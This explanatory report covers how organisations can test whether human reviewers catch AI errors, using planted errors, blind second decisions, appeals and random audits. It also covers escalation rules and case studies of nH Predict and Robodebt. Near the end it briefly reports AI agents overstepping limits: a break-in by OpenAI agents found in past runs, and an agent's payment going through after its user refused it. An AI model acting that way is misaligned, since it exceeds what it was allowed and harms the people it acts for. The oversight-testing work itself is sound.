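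A high threshold isn't always a fault, since a sensible reviewer demands more evidence when errors are rare. The method also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true of real cases. It fails for perfect scores because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the number of overrides and one case to the total, so that 20 catches out of 20 count as 20.5 out of 21.

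*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a threshold of about 0.7. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, so they had more trouble noticing what the AI had missed. An error counted as caught if an expert gave the AI's rating a low mark for agreement, which is easier than overturning a decision in an office where overrides are unwelcome.

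The airport study could not calculate either measure because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections. An office can avoid this problem by planting correct outputs and recording the reason for every override.

### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 16 planted errors out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 80%, but 20 is a small sample. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of planted errors, a common formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

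(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²]) / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

For 16 catches out of 20, this comes to (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or about 58% to 92%, so the reviewer might be missing anywhere from about two errors in five to one in twelve. With 160 catches out of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%.

Measuring false override rates takes a large sample too. If a reviewer overrides one of 50 correct outputs, their true false override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10.5%. A test of that size could not reliably distinguish a reviewer who is reluctant to override from one who has become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

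Ranking individual reviewers takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. They needed about 100 projected images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.9 would have taken more images than any screener saw: 357 per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when most screeners scored so highly that their scores differed little.

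The airport data fitted a standard formula for how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

In the first half-year, screeners' scores on 93 images had a reliability of 0.7. With only 20 images, the reliability would have been 0.33, so two-thirds of the differences between screeners' scores would have been due to luck. Benefit files may vary more or less in difficulty than bags do, but a manager who disciplines the reviewer with the lowest score on 20 planted errors is probably punishing that person for bad luck.

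If ten reviewers each handle 70 cases a day and 3% of those are planted errors, each reviewer sees about two planted errors a day and needs almost ten weeks to reach 100. At six minutes each, those 100 cases take ten hours of the reviewer's time. The whole team gets through 105 planted errors in a week, so managers can quickly get a fair estimate of the team's catch rate but need longer to judge individual reviewers. The number of misses that should prompt a restriction on the system depends on the harm at stake and has to be calculated separately.

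### When planted errors mislead

A precise catch rate is still misleading if the planted errors differ from the AI's real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong dates but only 30% of the cases in which the AI has misunderstood someone's circumstances. If the planted errors are split evenly between the two types, the test gives a catch rate of 60%. If wrong dates make up only a tenth of the AI's real errors and the rest are misunderstandings, the true figure is 36%. Reporting the catch rate separately for each type of error avoids this problem and lets the organisation recalculate the total as it learns more about the AI's errors. The test still can't include mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

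#### Reviewers who recognise the test

Office reviewers can sometimes tell that a file is a test, just as baggage screeners can tell when an image of a gun has been badly pasted into an X-ray. A planted file might use last year's form or belong to a claimant who never answers the phone. Colleagues may warn each other about "the one with the two landlords". Reviewers who recognise the test will score well and go on missing real errors.

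Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest preparing complete images of bags with threats inside, which experts can check for flaws beforehand. An office could similarly prepare a complete file containing a known error instead of altering a live one. Airports can use complete images only where screeners can't see that the bag on the belt is a different one, and an office can't use a complete file when the claimant is sitting across the desk. The organisation should also retire each file after a few uses and track whether reviewers catch the error in a particular file more often over time. To check that the test files are well disguised, it could ask reviewers to guess which of their recent cases were tests and see whether they do better than chance.

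#### Disputed right answers

Experienced staff may disagree about whether a tenancy agreement looks genuine. If the organisation plants only files on which its experts agree, the scoring is fair but the test is too easy, because real errors often occur in doubtful cases. If it includes doubtful cases, it may mark down a reviewer for a reasonable judgement.

When experts disagree about the right decision, a test can score something narrower. Experts who disagree about the cleaner's honesty may still agree that the AI overlooked her tenancy agreement, so the test can record whether the employee noticed. This works less well for fairness, because no system can satisfy all its definitions at once. An organisation has to choose a definition before it can plant an "unfair" output, and the test then measures whether reviewers apply that definition.

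#### Risks to real cases

The most dangerous way to run a seeded-error test is to change the AI's recommendation on a live case. If the wrong decision is not blocked before it takes effect, an honest person can lose their rent money because of a quality check. Old or invented files are much safer, but old files contain personal data, so the organisation should remove identifying details. It should also keep decisions on planted files out of the AI's training data and the published statistics.

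Planted errors also take attention away from real people. At 3% of 700 cases a day, they take about two hours of the team's time, which is probably worth it in a benefit office. In a hospital, a simulated emergency could distract a doctor from a real one, so such tests may belong in training sessions. The EDPS cites research showing that direct exposure to a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias.

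### Blind second decisions

A blind second decision avoids most of these problems because it uses real cases and real errors. A second person decides the case from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. If the two human decisions differ, a third person determines which one is right.

The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people decide the same case. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both people decide without knowing the other's decision. Only the parallel check is a good test of a reviewer, because someone who has seen the first decision can anchor on it. When an AI is involved, the second person must not see its answer either. Otherwise both people may follow the same wrong recommendation, and their agreement will look like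 evidence that it was right.

Disagreement between the two people doesn't prove the first one made a mistake. Suppose reviewers have accepted 400 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and a second person working blind is right 90% of the time. On average, that person will disagree with nine of the wrong decisions and 39 of the right ones. If the organisation counted all 48 disagreements as errors, it would estimate an error rate of 12%, when the true figure is 2.5%. The third person has to examine the 48 cases to find the nine errors, but this is far less work than re-examining all 400.

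A blind second decision won't reveal an error if both people make the same one. Such shared errors will be more common if both people lack the same information. For example, two Department for Work and Pensions employees who can't open the tenancy database may both refuse a cleaner's claim, but their agreement doesn't show that the refusal was correct.

Blind second decisions are also inefficient when errors are rare. If only 0.5% of accepted outputs are wrong, 400 second decisions will cover about two errors, which is too few to estimate a catch rate. Planting 100 errors would take a quarter of the effort and produce a usable estimate. It makes sense to use seeded errors to measure the catch rate, and a smaller number of blind second decisions to find out what real errors look like and whether the planted ones resemble them. A second decision made before the first takes effect can also prevent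 a wrongful refusal.

#### Withholding the AI's answer at random

An organisation can learn how much the AI influences its reviewers by hiding the AI's answer in a random share of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes such an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in which people made pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity.

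One such comparison may not be enough. The same book cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. A test in the tool's first month would have overstated its lasting influence.

### How often reviewers switch

If reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, the organisation can count how often they switch to the AI's answer. A single switching rate is as ambiguous as an agreement rate, because switching is useful when the AI is right and harmful when the AI is wrong.

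If an AI is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a reviewer judging alone is right in 80%, with independent errors, they will disagree in 260 cases. The AI will be right in 180 of those and the reviewer in 80.

| | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Overall switching rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating reviewer | 70% | 20% | 55% | 910 |
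| Undiscriminating reviewer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 850 |
| Reviewer who always switches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 900 |

The first two reviewers switch about equally often, but only the discriminating one improves on the AI's 900 correct decisions. The undiscriminating reviewer would get more decisions right by accepting every AI output.

Planted errors also let the organisation calculate the two rates separately, because it knows when the AI was wrong. In *EduPanel*, experts rated the videos themselves before seeing the AI's ratings. They then revised 17% of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong, but the study counted only 17% of the revisions in the second group as misdirected. The AI therefore misled experts in under 4% of the ratings where it was wrong, and improved 16% of the ratings where it was right. A monitor who looked only at revisions could have mistaken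 this for indiscriminate deference, and would have missed many of the errors experts caught, because they often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating.

Recording a first answer does not always protect reviewers from the AI's errors, as the physicians in the heart-sound trial showed. Reviewers who know they can revise may also enter a careless first answer, which makes the AI look more helpful than it is. The organisation can check for this by comparing the accuracy of first answers and blind second decisions on similar cases.

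### From compliance checklists to tests

Regulators may eventually want proof that oversight works. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe ways to test compliance, ranging from checklists to experiments.

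A checklist turns each requirement into an item an auditor can tick. The sample items cover whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether they are adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. Checking these takes little effort and would catch an organisation that had done nothing, but an office could tick all three boxes while its reviewers caught only one error in twenty. Polish counsellors already distrusted their algorithm, but that awareness did not lead them to override it. A longer checklist might cover skills or the maximum length of a shift, but there is no obvious place to stop adding items.

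In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether the overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups of overseers different kinds of explanation. These tests need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from a hiring tool may not apply to a credit-scoring one. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, though a software update or a change of staff would be a good reason to repeat them.

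Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it would miss an organisation that clearly passes the checklist while its oversight is failing. A better trigger would be evidence from the reviews themselves, such as a sharp fall in review times, together with a small routine test that every deployer of a high-risk system has to run. Seeded errors would suit the routine test because an office can put them in its normal queue without hiring a research team for each round.

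Their position paper does not try out any of these tests. It does point out that a vague standard leaves small firms unable to tell whether they comply, and lets almost any arrangement pass if auditors accept a justification written afterwards. European standards bodies are working on more concrete criteria. Until those exist, a deployer can set its own target catch rate before the test and publish the result. The EDPS lists this kind of publication among measures, drawn from work by the legal scholar Johann Laux, for designing oversight that assumes people will sometimes fail. DWP, for instance, could publish its employees' catch rate next to its assurance that they make the final decision.

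## What appeals, complaints and outcomes reveal

Suppose DWP refuses the cleaner's advance, then pays it when she asks again with her tenancy agreement attached. DWP now has reason to think its first decision was wrong. Evidence like this comes from real cases, so it can expose errors that nobody thought to plant in a test. But it arrives after the harm, and mostly from people who were able to object.

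| Evidence | When it arrives | Errors it tends to miss | How it helps to separate a faulty model from failed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal reversals | Weeks to years later | Refusals of people too ill, busy or uninformed to appeal, and mistakes in the person's favour | Useful if someone records what the AI recommended and why the decision changed |
| Complaints | Days or weeks later | Cases where people blame themselves or don't know a system was involved | Weak alone, though many similar complaints suggest a shared cause, such as bad data |
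| Tribunal and court rulings | Months to years later | Cases the organisation settles or drops first | Strong if the rule itself is unlawful, since reviewers who applied it correctly could not have fixed it |
| Staff warnings | Often first, sometimes before launch | Patterns invisible in single cases, and problems staff are afraid to report | Good, because staff see both the bad outputs and how little time they have to check them |
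| Random outcome audits | As soon as the organisation runs them, unless the outcome takes time to emerge | Rare errors, and facts missing from the file | Strong, because the auditor can compare the right answer with the AI's and the reviewer's |
| Differences between groups | Once each group has enough cases | Errors spread evenly across groups, and groups nobody records | Useful if the organisation compares the gap in the AI's recommendations with the gap in final decisions |

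A reversal on appeal does not show who made the mistake. If the tenancy agreement was in the cleaner's file all along, the employee missed it, but if the cleaner sent it only with her second request, the employee may have decided correctly on the evidence available. It takes an appeals officer a minute or two to record which happened, but this is very hard to reconstruct a year later.

Group comparisons need similar care. Suppose an AI recommends refusing 10% of applicants born in the country and 14% of those born abroad. If the final refusal rates are 8% and 9%, reviewers have narrowed the gap, but if they are 8% and 15%, reviewers have widened it. Neither result proves that the refusals were wrong, because the two groups' circumstances may differ. Reversal counts don't reliably show which group had more wrongful refusals either, because if one group appeals five times as often as the other,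 equal numbers of wrongful refusals could produce five times as many reversals.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has made one appeal statistic widely known. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs are patients, or families of patients, in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. They say UnitedHealth relied on the tool to stop paying for care the patients' doctors thought they needed.

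In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both figures are less reliable than they appear. The 90% is the alleged share of denials reversed on appeal, and the plaintiffs state it "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not claim first-hand knowledge. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

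Better figures for Medicare Advantage come from KFF, a health research organisation. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve care in advance, and that insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals appealed. For 2025, Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* reports a KFF estimate of 67% overturned, based on newly published insurer data. These figures cover many insurers and all kinds of care, so they don't show how often nH Predict was involved in a wrongful denial, but they suggest that appeals are far more common than 0.2% and that most succeed.

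#### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about both numbers. It says the 90% figure appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market, not UnitedHealth's own plans.

The company also denies that nH Predict refuses anyone care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve care but not refuse it. The company says that if they can't tell whether care is necessary, they pass the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict.

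If this is accurate, the reversal rate measures how often appeals overturn doctors' decisions, after new evidence may have been added, rather than how often the AI is wrong. But the tool could still influence those decisions indirectly. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. Each review is an opportunity to end coverage, so a tool that prompts earlier reviews could lead to more denials even if no doctor sees its estimate.

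The plaintiffs describe much less independence. They allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and disciplined or fired those who deviated. UnitedHealth denies this too. One way to check the allegation is to compare the date coverage ended with the date the tool projected. If the two usually match, even for patients who were recovering slowly, the reviewers were probably following the tool.

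#### Where the case stands

Most of the plaintiffs' claims failed in February 2025, when the court held that federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's contracts with its members, in which it promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The *Order* (2026) issued by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March requires the company to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how it evaluated and disciplined the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company does not have to hand over the source code.

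The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Unlike the reversal rate, this figure does not depend on who appealed. But it doesn't show whether the increase came from the tool or from other changes naviHealth brought, such as new staff and procedures.

No court has decided whether the denials were wrongful, and as of September 2026 no judge had allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all affected patients. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for that and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because on 1 September she gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose further changes (US District Court for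 the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

### Why a reversal rate says little about decisions nobody appealed

The "90% error rate" that circulated widely online in September 2026 covers only denials that somebody challenged, as Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Even if both of the plaintiffs' figures were correct, they would not show that 90% of all denials were wrong. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, so this was not a defence of UnitedHealth.

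Two imaginary insurers show the problem. Each refuses 100,000 claims, receives 200 appeals and reverses 180 of them.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 (1%) | 90,000 (90%) |
| Wrongly refused patients who appeal | 180 (18%) | 180 (0.2%) |
| Correctly refused patients who appeal | 20 (0.02%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Share of refusals appealed | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Share of appeals reversed | 90% | 90% |

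The two insurers have identical appeal statistics, although one made 90 times as many errors as the other. The reversal rate matches the overall error rate only for Insurer B, where patients with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal.

The limits can be calculated for any organisation. Let *q* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

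*qr* and *qr* + (1 − *q*)

The lower limit assumes that every refusal nobody appealed was correct, and the upper limit assumes that every one was wrong. The plaintiffs' figures give a range from 0.18% to 99.98%. KFF's figures for 2024 give a range from about 9% to 98%, which is still very wide, but the lower limit is useful because it shows that insurers fully or partly reversed about one in eleven of all their refusals, counting those nobody appealed in the total.

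The error rate among refusals that nobody appealed is probably below the reversal rate, because patients with a strong case and a supportive doctor have the most reason to appeal. This is only a guess, though, because the sickest patients may have the best cases but be least able to pursue them. The plaintiffs say that two patients died while their appeals were pending.

Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. According to the complaint, Glennette Kell won her first appeal in September 2023, when an independent reviewing organisation found that she still needed skilled nursing. The same organisation rejected her next appeal about two weeks later, although she says she still could not walk. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually gives up when an appeal reaches a judge, so some reversals may show only that the company chose not to argue.

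### Robodebt

The evidence about nH Predict leaves room for doubt. Australia's government had much clearer evidence that its Robodebt scheme was wrong but kept it running for years.

Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. Its software compared the annual income in people's tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. When the two did not match and the person supplied no better evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

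Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims A$550 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. Their annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden that amount in each fortnight on benefits. Under a simplified rule that takes back 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, they appear to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, when they owe nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular earnings.

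#### Removing the human check

Before Robodebt, officials investigated selected mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The new scheme, piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, left most of that work to benefit recipients, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. The government could now send about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases officials had previously handled in a year.

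Some staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but the EDPS notes that many processed them without a proper review. Checking the software's arithmetic would have achieved little, since it was usually correct. To find the errors, a reviewer had to obtain payslips or question the rule, and the scheme saved money because officials no longer obtained payslips.

#### The warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services gave the first warning in late 2014, before the scheme began, when they advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging or the need to change the law.

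Complaints multiplied once the scheme expanded. By early 2017 people were publishing accounts of false debts online, and staff handling the cases were warning senior officials that the debts were wrong. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove that someone owed money. Carney made several similar rulings that year.

The government accepted defeat in these cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public. First-level decisions were private, so one person's victory did not help others with the same kind of false debt.

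Two outside inquiries also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not rule on whether averaging was legal. In June a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, and the government declined.

Court cases finally ended the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt to zero before a judge could rule on it. Deanna Amato also sued. In September the government's top legal adviser concluded that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. On 19 November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Eight days later it conceded Amato's case.

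#### The Royal Commission

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that two departments had misled the Ombudsman, including by withholding the 2014 legal advice. Without that advice, the most important document, the Ombudsman could do little with the complaints it received.

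The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts. People in such distress may never complain or appeal, and people who pay because they assume the government's figures are right do not complain either. Checking even 100 randomly chosen debts against payslips would very likely have exposed the problem without anyone having to object.

Holmes recommended that officials identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of the department's head. This addresses the right failure, because caseworkers could repay people one at a time but only senior officials could abandon the rule.

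#### Repayment and compensation

In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million that it had collected through about 470,000 debts. It also settled a class action, and Justice Murphy approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the settlement led to about A$112 million in payments in 2022. Lawyers Weekly's *Largest class action settlement in Australian history poised for approval* puts the original settlement at A$1.2 billion, but this includes repayments of wrongful debts.

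The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence of what ministers and officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed the first settlement in September 2024. Justice Beach (2026) approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The judgment's summary describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reports that it will also pay up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for the appeal's costs, bringing the total to A$548.5 million.

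Compensation again depended on people coming forward. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave them until 6 March 2026 to register or lose the right to claim. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation, which averages A$3,800 each before any deductions. The scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, but some of them may not have been eligible for the new money, so the gap between the two figures does not show how many missed out.

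The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income* said that payments should start before the end of 2026. In August, Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that financed the class action had gone to the appeals court over its own share. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

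### Combining appeals with random audits

An organisation can fill the gap in its appeal statistics by auditing a random sample of decisions that nobody contested. Suppose a benefit office refuses 20,000 requests a year. People appeal 400 refusals, and the office reverses 240 of them because the original decision was wrong. It also audits 400 of the 19,600 refusals that nobody appealed and finds 12 wrong.

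| | Refusals | Errors found | Estimated wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| Not appealed | 19,600 | 12 in a sample of 400 | 590 (95% interval about 340 to 1,010) |
| Total | 20,000 | – | 830, or about 4% |

The office would have found only 240 errors from appeals alone. If it had applied the 60% reversal rate to every refusal, it would have estimated 12,000. At an hour per case, the audit takes 400 hours, about a quarter of one employee's working year.

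Appeals alone can't show whether the AI or the review is at fault, so the office also needs to audit some cases in which reviewers overrode the AI. Suppose the AI recommended every refusal, including the 830 wrong ones. If reviewers correctly overrode another 4,500 recommendations to refuse, the AI made about 5,330 errors and reviewers caught 84% of them. If they correctly overrode only 450, the AI made about 1,280 errors and reviewers caught 35%. The model is much better in the second case and the review much worse, but the appeals look the same in both.

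The auditor should decide each case again without seeing the first decision, and contact the person affected when the file is incomplete. An auditor of Robodebt who looked only at annual income would have kept confirming false debts.

The sample should include approvals as well as refusals, since hardly anyone appeals a decision in their own favour. It can also include extra cases from groups that rarely appeal, such as people who need an interpreter. If it does, the office has to calculate the error rate separately for each group and multiply it by the number of uncontested decisions in that group. Pooling the sample would give the extra cases too much weight.

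Case files don't show some errors. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. To learn this, it could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, provided the loans are small enough not to push anyone into serious debt. A benefit office could do the same with small advances. Refusing eligible people at random would also produce data, but an office should not do this because people could lose money they need for rent.

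Someone has to read the appeals and audit results together. If three successful appeals and four audited cases all involve people who have just moved house, the office should treat the seven mistakes as one problem. It should correct those decisions immediately and start a look-back review to find other people refused for the same reason.

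## When to escalate, and how far to restrict the system

A cluster of wrongful refusals or a poor score on a seeded-error test should lead to *escalation*, which means passing the suspected breakdown to someone with authority to restrict or stop the system. While an office waits for certainty, it continues to refuse honest people, but stopping the system after every disappointing result delays everyone's payments and soon teaches staff to ignore warnings.

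### Setting a trigger

People can agree more easily on what counts as a bad score before they have seen one. Suppose a team of reviewers normally catches 80% of planted errors. The office could plant 20 and agree beforehand to escalate if the team catches 11 or fewer.

If *c* is the team's true catch rate and the catches are independent, the chance of escalating is the sum, for *x* from 0 to 11, of

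C(20, *x*) *c*ˣ (1 − *c*)²⁰⁻ˣ

where C(20, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* errors out of 20. If the true rate is still 80%, the chance is about 1%. If it has fallen to 50%, the chance is about 75%, so one test misses a severe decline a quarter of the time and two tests in a row miss it about 6% of the time.

The rule often misses smaller declines. If the catch rate has fallen to 65%, only 24% of tests will lead the office to escalate. If the office uses 100 planted errors and escalates at 70 or fewer catches, false alarms stay at about 1%, and it would notice a fall to 65% nearly nine times in ten. The ten reviewers in the earlier example reviewed about 21 planted errors a day and 105 a week, so their office could use daily scores to spot a collapse and weekly scores to spot a slower decline.

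With 20 planted errors, moving the limit has these effects:

| Escalate at or below | Chance of escalating if the true rate is 80% | Chance of escalating if it is 50% | False alarms a year, testing weekly | False alarms a year, testing quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 catches | 0.3% | 59% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 11 catches | 1.0% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 12 catches | 3.2% | 87% | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 13 catches | 8.7% | 94% | 4.5 | 0.35 |
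| 14 catches | 20% | 98% | 10 | 0.8 |

The best limit depends on how much worse it is to miss a breakdown than to raise a false alarm. A team that catches 50% of errors is 0.625ˣ × 2.5²⁰⁻ˣ times as likely to catch exactly *x* out of 20 as a team that catches 80%. This ratio is about 22 for 11 catches, and each extra catch divides it by four.

Suppose that before the test, the office put the chance of such a decline at one in 20. A score of 11 raises that chance to about 53%, and a score of 12 raises it to 22%. If a missed breakdown and a false alarm are equally bad, the office should escalate at 11 or below. The limit should be 12 if a missed breakdown is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 13 if it is 16 times as bad.

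That comparison accounts for both severity and reversibility. An office can later pay £20 that it wrongly withheld, but a later payment can't undo an eviction or a missed cancer. A false alarm also does less harm if it leads to a second test instead of a shutdown, so an office could repeat the test at 13 and restrict the system at 11.

The limit depends on test frequency because a missed breakdown continues until the next test. With quarterly testing, that takes about 13 weeks instead of one, so a miss does roughly 13 times as much harm, which raises the limit by nearly two catches. A breakdown also has more time to begin between quarterly tests. An office that tests weekly with a limit of 11 should therefore use about 13 if it switches to quarterly testing, and it would still have a false alarm only about once in three years.

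The office should escalate some failures after a single case, without any calculation. Examples are an override that has no effect on the payment system and an agent's payment that goes through after its user refused it.

### The first day after a bad result

Suppose the team catches 11 of the 20 errors on a Tuesday. The AI makes 700 recommendations a day, and 5% of them are wrong.

Someone should first check that the test itself worked. The planted files might never have reached the queue, the key document might have been unreadable, or the software might have failed to record overrides. This check should have a deadline measured in hours, because it could otherwise go on indefinitely. Meanwhile, the office can hold back the refusals that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

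It also needs a rough idea of how many people the breakdown has harmed. If the AI makes *N* recommendations a day, a share *e* of them is wrong, the catch rate has fallen from *c*₀ to *c*₁, and *T* working days have passed since the last good test, the number of extra errors that got through is at most about

*Ne*(*c*₀ − *c*₁)*T*

With a fall from 80% to 55% and 15 working days since the last good test, this comes to about 130 people. Because the catch rate is based on only 20 errors, the figure could be anywhere from 30 to 240, and it will be lower if the decline began recently. Even so, the decision-maker can see that the problem involves dozens or hundreds of people, not thousands.

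Before anyone changes the software, the office should save the decision logs, the model version, the settings and the planted files, and ask the provider to keep whatever it holds. Otherwise, an update could make it impossible to establish what reviewers had seen. Old records can also reveal harm that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI found one of the break-ins by its agents by reviewing billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

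By the end of the day, a named person should have chosen an interim restriction, told those who need to know and written down the conditions for lifting it.

### Who should be able to stop the system

The office manager, the obvious person to decide whether to stop the system, usually also answers for how many cases the office closes. Stopping the system makes the queue grow the same afternoon and hurts the manager's own figures, while any harm from letting it run falls on claimants, many of whom will never appeal. With the chance of a breakdown at about 53%, even an honest manager can plausibly justify waiting for another test.

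The power to stop the system should therefore go to someone whose pay and targets don't depend on throughput. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to name an executive accountable for the risks of their own AI use. It also recommends that boards become more willing to let internet services go down briefly while staff fix them. The advice concerns hacking, but a similar board decision would help here, because people find it much easier to order an interruption that their superiors have already accepted.

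Someone who is not responsible for the queue may stop the system too readily. To guard against this, that person should see how many claimants are waiting and for how long, and should be accountable for harm caused by delays as well as errors. They need to care about the claimants, but they should not get a bonus for clearing the queue.

Starting a restriction should also be easier than lifting one. A reviewer or the office manager could be allowed to restrict the system for a day, while only the independent person could restore it. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and a way to stop the system without asking the IT department and waiting for a slot in its schedule.

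Agents can make a system even harder to stop. Reid and colleagues explain that an organisation can act on the whole system when it governs every agent in it, but not when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment. An organisation can then withdraw its own agent's passwords and payment rights, but its partners' agents may carry on with the task. The partners' agreement should specify who can halt the shared process.

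### Choosing a restriction

An office has many options between carrying on and switching everything off:

| Response | What it protects | What it costs | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sampling | Future claimants, by showing sooner how bad the problem is | Staff time | As the only response while serious harm continues |
| Rest or rotation of reviewers | Cases that tired reviewers would misjudge | Reviewing hours, and time for replacements to learn | When reviewers see the errors but fear overriding |
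| Lower volume | The cases still under review, which get more time | A queue, or more work for the fallback process | When reviewers already had enough time |
| Excluded case types | The people for whom the AI is most often wrong | A separate process for those cases | When nobody knows where the errors are |
| Mandatory second review | People whose case the first reviewer misjudged | About twice the reviewing time | When the second reviewer sees the first answer |
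| Advice-only use | People whom the AI's output would affect automatically | A human decision on every case | When reviewers already approve nearly everything |
| Fallback process | Everyone, from the AI's errors | Slower decisions, and more human errors | When nobody has tested it |
| Suspension without a fallback | Everyone, from new wrong decisions | Delay for every applicant | When people urgently need a decision |

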